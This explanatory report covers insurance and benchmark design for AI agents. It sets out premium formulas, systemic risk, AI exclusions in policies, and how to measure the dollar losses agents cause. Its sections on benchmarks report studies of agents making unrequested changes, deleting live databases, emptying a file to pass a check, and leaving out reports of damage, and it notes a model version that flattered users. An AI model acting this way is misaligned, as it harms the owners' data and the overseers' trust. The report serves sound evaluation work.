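If an agent causes a $100,000 loss, a $10,000 deductible reduces the claim to $90,000, and a $50,000 limit caps the payment at $50,000. With a 10% chance of such a loss each year, the insurer's expected payout is 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000 a year. The client still bears half of each loss, which could be enough to close a small firm.

The altered version of B, which ruins $500 worth of files in 40% of jobs, costs the client the same $10,000 a year on average. But none of its losses exceeds the deductible, so the insurer expects to pay nothing.

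The premium has to be higher than the expected payout, because the insurer also has running costs, wants a profit and must hold money for bad years. Actuaries call these additions loadings. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for agents that multiplies severity, probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the client's industry and the chance that one cause will bring many claims at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin. With a 20% loading for simultaneous claims, a 10% margin and no other adjustments, B's premium would be

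$5,000 × 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ $6,667

B's completion rate of 60% supplies almost none of this:

| Ingredient | What the completion rate reveals | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of claims | 40% of jobs fail, but not that only 1 failure in 200 destroys data | Tests that imitate the client's own work |
| Severity | Nothing | Past claims, and deliberate attempts to provoke the worst failures |
| Deductible and limit | Nothing | The contract |
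| Amount of use | Nothing | Usage records |
| Tail loading | Nothing | Losses across many clients and years |

Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so benefits if this market grows.

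### One customer, one task, one trace

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes using traces, the recorded sequences of an agent's actions, to price the losses agents cause. The insured unit is an "episode", which consists of one customer, one task and one trace. It includes the customer because customers differ in how much they can lose. The paper assumes average assets of $2,000 for customers whose agents mostly look things up, $35,000 for software companies and $250,000 for financial operations.

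An insurer quotes a price before a job has produced a trace, so it has to rely on traces from similar completed jobs. The paper therefore restricts cover to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions. By this standard, an insurer could cover an agent that only repairs a company's code, but not a general-purpose agent.

The expected claim for an episode is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

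Here p is the probability of a loss, v is a discount for weak evidence that the agent caused it, and ρ is the share of the claim that the customer agrees to bear. The last part is the average payment after the deductible and limit. The premium is

P = (1 + θ) × E(L) + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

The first term is the expected claim plus a percentage, θ, for the insurer's costs. The second is a fraction, λ, of the 95% CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

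The paper prices one coding job in detail. An agent must fix how a program reads dates and then run a migration, which rewrites records in a live database. The agent takes ten actions, only two of which change anything. Each action's risk score is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of its reach, its uncertainty, its timing and how clearly the logs link it to any damage. Reading a file scores zero because it is fully reversible. Editing the program scores 0.081, and the migration scores 0.90 × 0.69, or 0.621.

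The score for the whole trace, R, combines the average action with the worst:

R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 ≈ 0.290

An S-shaped curve turns this score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) ≈ 22.1%

The assumed loss is $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administrative fee, the published premium is $12,324.

Two steps in this example don't follow the usual definitions. Elsewhere, the paper averages the worst 20% of actions, which in a ten-action trace means the worst two. Using their average, 0.351, lowers p to about 13%. The published CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is also too low at $18,327. If more than 5% of cases end in a loss, the worst 5% are all losses, so their average must be at least $29,200. Correcting both steps barely changes the premium.

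The last column of the table adds contract terms, which the paper's example leaves out: a $2,000 deductible, a $25,000 limit, a 20% share for the customer and a 10% discount for uncertain evidence.

| | Published | Recalculated | Recalculated with contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 22.1% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Insurer's cost per loss | $29,200 | $29,200 | $18,000 |
| Expected claim | $6,453 | $3,784 | $2,333 |
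| 95% CVaR | $18,327 | $29,200 | $18,000 |
| Premium | $12,324 | about $12,800 | about $7,900 |

No client would pay $12,800 to insure a routine code repair if a cheaper precaution were available. The paper assumes that an engineer's review costs $80, so a review would pay for itself here if it prevented just over 2% of the expected loss. The same formula can also trigger a review. The system raises an alert when the estimated chance of a loss passes 15% and the next action is hard to reverse, so in the example it stops the migration. With the recalculated probability, it would let the migration run. An insurer using such a threshold would need to know how reliable the probability estimate is.

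### How much of the evidence is real

The paper reports four main results, which rest on different mixtures of real and assumed data:

| Result | Real data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569 | None | Customers, traces, failure rates and losses |
| An expert left 295 of 300 labels unchanged | Coding traces and the expert's judgment | Dollar values |
| Reviews triggered by traces cut the 95% CVaR by 72% | 1,000 coding traces | Customers, dollar values and the effect of a review |
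| The risk score ranked failures with an AUC of 0.637 | 5,000 coding traces and their outcomes | That failing a task is a fair proxy for causing a loss |

The first result comes from a simulation of 25,000 episodes that compares trace-based prices with a single price for every user of the same model. The simulation draws a true failure probability for each episode and generates the trace from that probability with a little noise added, so the traces are bound to be informative. The ranking of episodes by estimated risk had a correlation of 0.948 with the true ranking.

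An insurer could remove much of the unfairness of a single price without using traces, by asking what kind of work the agent does. The assumed average claim per episode is $75,200 for financial work, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work, and $300 for documents. A single price equal to the overall average of $19,900 overcharges the three lower-risk groups by $17,000 to $19,600 per episode and undercharges financial customers by about $55,000.

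The expert who accepted 295 of 300 labels was checking suggested answers, which is easier than labeling traces from scratch. In the audit, the explanation of the loss received a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. The paper treats the audit as support for the labeling rules, not for the dollar amounts.

In the third result, the system called for a review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This reduced the CVaR to about $3,100 and sent 18.8% of episodes to review. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool, affected 25.7% of episodes and left a CVaR of about $5,000. The comparison suggests that decisions about when to intervene should consider what is at stake as well as which tool the agent uses. However, the reviews were simulated, the share of losses they prevented was assumed, and people miss many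 errors in practice.

An AUC of 0.637 means that a randomly chosen failed run had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools did only slightly better, at 0.676, and its scores would be harder to explain to a customer disputing a premium. Both figures concern failures on coding tasks, most of which presumably harmed nobody. In customer service, the relationship between risk score and failure can even reverse, because an agent may fail by doing too little when a policy prevents it from acting.

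The paper's dollar severities are its weakest part because no systematic claims history exists for agents. It checks their scale against 31 public losses, most of which didn't involve an AI agent. These range from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot's advice to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payment network. For financial work, the paper assumes that each episode has a 15% chance of producing a claim, and that claims average $501,000. That implies an average loss of about $75,000 per episode, and a firm would be unlikely to keep using an agent that cost it so much. The figures are therefore useful for testing a pricing method, but not for setting actual prices.

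Even in the simulation, good information about risk didn't guarantee that an insurer would stay solvent. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising λ to 1 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance at the higher premiums.

### When one fault hits every client

Charging every job for its own worst cases would be excessive if losses were independent, because premiums from clients without a loss could cover the other clients' losses. The charge makes more sense if many clients can have a loss at the same time. Insurers call this accumulation, and such a loss is systemic.

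Suppose there is a probability q each year of a shared failure, such as a faulty update to a model that every client uses. Let μ₀ be the average payout per client in an ordinary year and μ₁ the average in a year with a shared failure. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows that as the number of clients grows, the variance of the average payout approaches

q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of clients doesn't appear in this formula. Adding clients averages out their separate accidents but not an event that happens to all of them.

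For B's clients, μ₀ is $5,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update makes B destroy one database for every client, so that μ₁ is $50,000. The table shows the standard deviation of the average payout per client.

| Clients | Independent losses only | With a 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,800 | $16,300 |
| 100 | $1,580 | $4,750 |
| 10,000 | $158 | $4,480 |
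| 1 million | $16 | $4,480 |

The shared failure raises the expected payout only from $5,000 to $5,450, so a premium of $6,667 still looks adequate. An insurer with 10,000 clients would collect about $67 million a year, but in the year of the bad update it would owe $500 million, leaving a shortfall of about $433 million. With a million clients, the shortfall would be about $43 billion, and the chance of it would still be 1% a year.

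Spreading clients over several models helps if the models fail independently. With three equal groups, the floor in the last column would fall from about $4,480 to $2,600. Insurers may not be able to spread clients much further, because Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. Many developers keep a second provider's model as a backup for outages, but switching models doesn't restore what an agent has deleted.

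A model update can change the behavior of many agents at once. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it about a week later. Insurers can also face many claims at once because clients share software tools and cloud services, or because a court ruling makes many clients liable for something they all do. Trout and colleagues think this risk is still low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly as businesses come to depend on the same few providers.

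Insurers can limit their share of a systemic loss by capping payouts, buying insurance of their own (reinsurance) or refusing to cover the shared cause. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses that start with a failure in the underlying model. That exclusion could remove much of the policy's value for an agent's owner, because an insurer could argue that almost any wrong deletion began with the model. Telling a model error from a bad configuration also requires detailed logs, which many clients may not keep.

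### What insurers cover in 2026

Most agent losses fall under policies that don't mention AI, an arrangement the industry calls silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk as of March 2026. Payment under silent cover isn't guaranteed, because the insurer and the client are left to argue after a loss about wording that predates agents.

Insurers have begun to replace the silence with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional ones in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives the publisher's descriptions:

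| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including code. That would cover practically every agent in this report.

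These forms apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property. Such policies generally don't count electronic data as tangible property, so a client whose agent deleted a database would more likely turn to a cyber or technology liability policy. Some insurers go further than the ISO forms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an "absolute" exclusion from W. R. Berkley that applies to policies covering company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties.

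Phillips (2026) writes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all of them use the forms yet. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the number of filings overstates how many clients have lost cover.

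Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mainly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, but an agent can destroy data with access that its owner deliberately gave it, as happened to the DataTalks.Club course platform. The head of Armilla, which sells AI cover, told Reuters that cases with no attacker and no unauthorized use of credentials are the harder ones. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not classify the loss as a cyber loss.

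A small market offers cover written specifically for AI:

| Product | What it covers | Published details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A developer's guarantee of its model's performance | On sale since 2018 |
| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for AI errors, including false output | Limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC AI Liability | Liability for failures of agents | Limit of $50 million, tied to an audit against the company's own standard |
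| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems and agents | Includes a program for Uber's autonomous vehicles |

Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 AI threats. Where an item took a visible position on a threat, it offered cover in 52.7% of cases, excluded the threat in 19.7% and was silent or ambiguous in the rest. These shares don't measure how much business has cover, because each item counts equally however many clients it has, and 14 of the 26 are products that advertise AI cover. The researchers also counted a threat as covered if the marketing material named it, so the contracts may pay for less.

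None of the 26 publicly offers to cover a model provider failure that affects many insured firms at once. Leung and colleagues judge that this risk fails three of their six tests of insurability: the losses aren't independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and an acceptable premium may not exist.

A $50 million limit is the most that one insurer has agreed to pay, not evidence that agents cause losses that large. Claims would be better evidence, but public figures are scarce. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" on an earnings call in October 2026. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so Doyle has a reason to argue against exclusions, but the company also sees claims from many clients.

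### Do exclusions mean that insurers expect large losses?

Insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, so there is some reason to read their exclusions as a forecast of losses. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast an airline chatbot's invented refund policy with later lawsuits over wrongful deaths and over AI-generated claims that a solar company says cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Lyons describes how a badly adjusted AI inspection system could approve an entire run of defective goods, leading to thousands of claims instead of one.

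Expected losses can fall even as severity rises, if incidents become rare enough. AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. If the frequency of insured losses fell by the same proportion, the average claim would have to become five times as large to keep the expected payout per unit of use unchanged. The estimate combines very different kinds of incident, and Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

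Insurers could adopt the same exclusions even if most agents were safe, because they lack the data to identify the safe ones. Suppose an insurer can't tell whether a client's agent destroys a database in one job in 500, like B, or one in 5,000. For a client with 50 jobs a year and the policy described earlier, the expected annual payout is $5,000 with the riskier agent and $500 with the safer one. If the two agents are equally common among clients, the insurer could charge the average, $2,750, plus its costs. But clients with the safer agent would then pay more than five times their expected claims. If they declined the cover, the insurer would lose an average of $2,250 a year on each remaining client. Excluding agents from the policy avoids this problem, known as adverse selection, until the insurer can tell the clients apart.

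Cyber insurance offers a precedent for AI cover. Lyons recalls that insurers once paid for hacking losses under policies whose premiums didn't account for them. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies that they could price. Claims Journal cites a Munich Re estimate that the cyber market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. AI cover may be following the same path, since insurers such as Munich Re already sell it.

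However, neither the existence of that cover nor the small number of claims so far rules out large losses. The cover's limits protect insurers from the most expensive individual failures, and insurers can keep the number of policies small.

Missing data is the better-supported explanation for now. Lyons attributes the exclusions to the speed at which AI losses can multiply and the lack of loss history, neither of which requires a high average loss. The large number of filings is also consistent with insurers wanting the option to withdraw. But a lawyer quoted by Jergler expects insurers to start using the forms soon. A wave of exclusions after large payouts would be much stronger evidence of high losses than the filings are.

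Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many AI policies they sold, the premiums they collected and the share they paid out in claims. Several years of these figures would show whether ordinary losses are higher or lower than insurers assumed. They would reveal much less about systemic losses. If a failure that hits many policyholders at once has a 1% chance of happening each year, insurers have about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years.

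## How to design a benchmark that counts losses

Insurers may need decades of claims to learn how often rare losses happen. A tester can collect some of that evidence much sooner by letting agents damage simulated assets. Seven steps turn an ordinary work benchmark into one that measures such losses.

### Step 1: Put assets at stake

The simulated workplace needs valuable things that the agent could lose, such as live records, backups and a payment account, and the agent needs the access to them that it would have in real work.

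In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) built a workplace of this kind around a fictional shop. They gave small open-weight models, which anyone can download, ordinary requests such as clearing out test data or freeing disk space. The shop ran on nine database systems, each with separate live and test data. One live record in 50 was a "canary", marked so that its loss would show the agent had done damage.

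The researchers also tried to recover records before counting them as lost. With default permissions, agents damaged canaries in 15.7% of runs on the ClickHouse database, but after recovery, the loss was permanent in 3.9% of runs. On Cassandra, which saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, recovery cut the rate from 14.4% to zero. These recoveries started seconds after the mistake. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default, so a tester should also check what an owner could recover a day later.

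A benchmark can only measure losses that can occur in its tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Only 1.4% were in management and 0.3% in legal work, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. A benchmark of losses with the same mix of tasks would show little about mistakes in contracts or budgets.

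### Step 2: Record every change the task didn't ask for

A grader who opens only the finished file will miss damage elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

One way to catch such harm is to compare the whole environment before and after each run. Kaya and colleagues first tested their comparison by damaging the data themselves and checking that the software detected the damage. Another way is to list the changes that each task permits and flag all others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, canceling the whole series is a breach even though the requested meeting is gone.

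The 11 models in that study made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The 12.8% figure includes ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when two emails match. The agent should ask before acting on these requests, but the goal counts as met whatever it does. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

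Some harm, such as sending a password to a stranger, leaves no trace in the final files. Before testers admit a scenario to the benchmark, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires them to log every channel that an out-of-scope action could use. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for logs. Kaya and colleagues found that the user got no usable report of the damage in a fifth or more of the harmful runs, usually because the agent reached its turn limit before writing one.

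The benchmark should record losses from ordinary mistakes as well as from unsafe decisions, because the client loses the same data either way. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes an agent that deliberately takes an unsafe route from one that makes a mistake while carrying out the right plan. That distinction helps developers fix the agent.

Testers also need a sample of tasks that they didn't select for harmful results. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses one automated test for success and another for a specific harm. In one task, an agent had to merge two files with a script that wouldn't add the same text twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user hadn't asked it to change. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. However, the researchers selected the 150 tasks from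 1,046 in which an earlier agent had succeeded and caused harm. Tasks like these are good for finding failures, but not for estimating how often failures occur.

### Step 3: Fix the loss values before testing

A count of breaches doesn't distinguish an unwanted calendar invitation from a destroyed database. The tester therefore needs a price for each kind of harm, based on what repairs, downtime and unrecoverable data would cost the owner. The prices should be final before the first run, so that no developer can choose prices that favor its own agent.

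The list of harms has to be fairly detailed. In the database study, 215 of the 392 runs with permanent loss under default permissions destroyed only canaries in a backup copy of the orders table, and the original orders survived. Losing a backup matters, especially if the original later fails, but it should count for less than losing both. The loss labels that *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* attaches to traces could help make such distinctions.

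The prices assigned to losses are partly arbitrary, but a rough estimate is easier to defend than an earnings metric that counts every destroyed database as a $0 loss. The tester can also publish the ranking under several price tables and show where it changes.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, use this approach to compare additions to a customer-service agent. The value of an addition per job is

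V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC

V is the value of a correct job, and L is the loss when the firm accepts a wrong one. ΔP is the increase in the share of correct jobs, ΔF is the reduction in the share of jobs that are wrong but accepted, and ΔC is the extra computing cost. If accepting a wrong result cost $2, giving the agent a written plan was worth $1.97 a job on the riskier tasks, and adding an automatic check at the end was worth $1.53. If it cost $200, the plan was worth $35 and the check $97.

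These figures imply that the ranking changes when a wrong result costs about $3.40. A firm can therefore choose between the two additions without knowing its exact loss, as long as it knows whether a wrong refund costs more than $3.40.

### Step 4: Repeat each task

Repeated attempts show whether an agent is consistent, but they add less evidence about rare losses than independent runs would. For each database, Kaya and colleagues ran 12 tasks in three wordings, with four models and three attempts per model, for a total of 432 runs. The three attempts had the same outcome 94% to 96% of the time.

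The confidence interval has to allow for this. The loss rate on MySQL was 15.3%, and treating all 432 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 12% to 19%. The researchers also used a clustered bootstrap, which draws 36 times at random from the 36 task versions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the loss rate from all the runs of the versions drawn. Over thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates ran from 7% to 25%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because different wordings of a task tended to have the same outcome too.

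### Step 5: Vary the conditions

An agent may look safe only because its instructions state its limits. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing the sentence that stated what Claude Code was authorized to do raised its rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Real users often leave that sentence out, so a benchmark should include requests both with and without it.

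The benchmark should also vary the agent's permissions. Kaya and colleagues compared default access with the restricted access that database vendors recommend. On Valkey, the restrictions cut the share of runs that permanently lost original records from 11.1% to zero, because they blocked the command that empties a whole database. On PostgreSQL, the share stayed at 4.9% because the agents could still delete individual rows. A loss rate therefore describes an agent with a particular set of permissions, and the tester should report a separate rate for each set.

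### Step 6: Charge for review

A benchmark should include in its costs all the time people spend checking the work, answering the agent's questions and investigating false alarms. In the customer-service experiment, the automatic check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. The computing for this check cost less than a cent per job. But if a person investigated each of the 99 rejections at a cost of $10, the review would cost $4.32 per job, averaged over all 229 jobs. Zhang and colleagues leave human review out of their figures but note that a real deployment would have to include it.

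Rejecting a result doesn't undo a refund the agent has already sent to the wrong customer, so the tester should still count that loss.

### Step 7: Give professionals the same tasks

People make ruinous mistakes too, as TV4's investigation of its deleted television series suggests. A firm deciding whether to replace a person with an agent needs to compare their losses under the same permissions and checks. Agent B loses an average of $200 per job. If a human administrator destroyed the same $100,000 database in one job in 2,000, the human's average loss would be $50, and switching to B would increase average losses by $150 per job. If the human needed a colleague's approval before deleting anything and B didn't, part of that difference would come from the approval rule.

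Measuring how often human professionals destroy data is expensive. By the rule of three, showing that they do so in fewer than one job in 500 takes about 1,500 jobs with no data destroyed, or $300,000 at $200 per job. A cheaper option is to start both people and agents at a known danger point, such as a failed login, and see what they do next.

Existing comparisons between humans and AI models provide little evidence about severe errors. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 office tasks to human workers and AI models and graded both with the same software. The humans averaged 27.79 points and the best model 17.91. Humans scored zero on 29% of tasks, compared with 38% to 51% for the models. But at least two people did each task, and the human score uses only the better submission. If each of two workers independently ruined 5% of files, both would ruin the same file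 only 0.25% of the time, so counting only the better submission would hide nearly all the damage.

Medicine offers a closer comparison. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) took 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, added 1,000 variants, and had specialists rate the possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In a randomized study, 101 physicians worked on the 100 original cases. AI assistance improved their scores, but they still scored lower than leading models working alone. The score combines missed and inappropriate actions, both weighted by severity, so it is better evidence about the overall quality of care than about how often physicians make the worst mistakes.

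Liability claims record real payments, but they are hard to convert into a rate per task. A claim exists only if someone notices the error, traces it to the professional and decides to pursue it. A count of claims also leaves out the tasks that went well. An agent's logged losses would include errors that nobody would have claimed for, so the agent could look far worse than the professionals even if it made errors at the same rate. Claims are therefore more useful for checking the cost of a severe error than for estimating how often professionals make one.

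### How recent work benchmarks compare

Most benchmarks of professional work skip several of these steps. *ShellBench* (2026) reviews seven such benchmarks and finds a safety component in only one, AutomationBench. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests long computer tasks, reports its detailed safety results in an appendix. The table compares four other benchmarks from 2026.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Does it record harm outside the deliverable? |
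|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Quality of the output, from 0 to 1 | No, the agent can write only to an output folder |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Requirements met, minus damage to the delivered file, with a minimum of zero | No |
| DAYJOB | Whether the delivered work meets every criterion | No |
| WorkBench | Final state of five simulated office databases | Yes, it counts harmful side effects but doesn't price them |

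Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), has the widest range of work, with 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. In many tasks, the output must meet a condition before it can earn any points. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something. A file that won't open also scores zero, so the score doesn't separate a failure that a client would notice at once from one that could wreck the machine. The researchers ran only some agents three times per task because of the cost.

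OmegaUse-OfficeVal comes closer to counting losses because it deducts points for damage that the user would have to repair. However, its scores cannot go below zero, which removes much of this information. An agent that earns 40 points and loses 50 gets the same score as one that earns nothing and loses 500. Zhou and colleagues set this minimum because nobody can list every way to damage a file. A loss benchmark has the same problem, so its total will always leave out some kinds of harm.

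DAYJOB (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 130 healthcare and finance tasks, with five attempts at each. Some criteria forbid specific errors, such as inventing test results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 24% of attempts in both fields.

One DAYJOB task shows why criteria need weights. Someone had entered a share price in South African rand instead of cents, so a fund's reports overstated its holdings by $25.7 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two other errors, worth a net $132,000, but missed this one. It failed the task, but it would also have failed if it had missed only one minor criterion. Finley and colleagues also publish results under a looser rule, which requires agents to meet only 95% of the criteria. Under that rule, an agent could spot the overstatement, wrongly allow the reports to go out before anyone corrected it, and still pass.

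WorkBench is the only one of the four benchmarks that records harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that these fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 failed 2.3% of tasks, so about four in five of its failures were harmful, compared with fewer than half of GPT-4's. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Harm became rarer because failures did. The benchmark also changed between the two results, and newer models may have seen its public answers.

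Estimating the dollar cost of each harmful side effect would make these counts more useful. Fable 5 cost 17 cents more per task than Claude Opus 4.8 and caused harm in 1.9% of tasks, compared with 2.5% for Opus. Ignoring Fable 5's slightly higher completion rate, the extra cost is worthwhile if the average side effect costs more than about $29.

### A scorecard for two agents

Suppose a tester has agents X and Y attempt each of 1,000 tasks four times, with each job priced at $200. Sun and colleagues report that leading agents cost $3 to $10 per run, so the 4,000 runs would cost $12,000 to $40,000 per agent.

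A reviewer spends $20 of time on every job. Y also stops to ask a question in 30% of jobs, and each answer costs another $20. X ruins working files in 40 runs and destroys a live database in 12. Y ruins working files in 80 runs and destroys a database in 2. The main price table lists ruined files at $500 and a destroyed database at $50,000.

| Per job | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $140 ($136 to $144) | $124 ($118 to $130) |
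| Review cost | $20 | $26 |
| Expected loss | $155 ($83 to $267) | $35 ($13 to $100) |
| 99% CVaR | $15,350 ($8,200 to $26,400) | $2,975 ($800 to $9,400) |
| pass^4 | 45% (42% to 48%) | 55% (52% to 58%) |
| Net result | −$35 | $63 |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for losses account only for random variation in the number of destroyed databases, and are calculated as if each one was destroyed in a different task. Both agents cause harm in more than 1% of runs, so the 99% CVaR adds information about severity.

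X wins on earnings and Y wins on the net result. The price at which they tie is the difference between their results before database losses, divided by the difference in how often they destroy a database:

(115 − 88) / (0.003 − 0.0005) = $10,800

The 115 is X's earnings minus the cost of review and ruined files, and the 88 is the same figure for Y. X is the better choice again if a destroyed database costs less than $10,800.

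| Price of a destroyed database | X's net result | Y's net result | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100.00 | $85.50 | X |
| $10,800 | $82.60 | $82.60 | Tie |
| $50,000 | −$35.00 | $63.00 | Y |
| $100,000 | −$185.00 | $38.00 | Y |

The tie point is uncertain because it depends on only 14 destroyed databases, and its rough 95% interval runs from about $6,200 to $40,000. At the main price of $50,000, Y's advantage of $98 per job has an interval of about $6 to $190. If X's 12 destroyed databases all came from three tasks that it failed on every attempt, the interval would run from $271 in Y's favor to $75 in X's, so the tester couldn't be confident about the ranking.

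An agent that does nothing would have the best CVaR, but it would also earn nothing, which is why the scorecard puts income beside losses. At $50,000 per database, doing nothing beats X, and the database's owner should prefer it. But inaction can also cause harm. In the medical study by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the AI systems. When a client depends on the work, such as renewing an expiring insurance policy, the price table needs an entry for failing to act.

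The net result can also hide rare, severe losses, as it did for the two versions of agent B. If another agent had Y's earnings and review cost and never destroyed a database, but ruined $500 worth of files in 7% of jobs, its net result would also be $63. A client who couldn't survive a $50,000 loss should prefer that agent to Y, but can identify it only if the tester publishes the separate figures.
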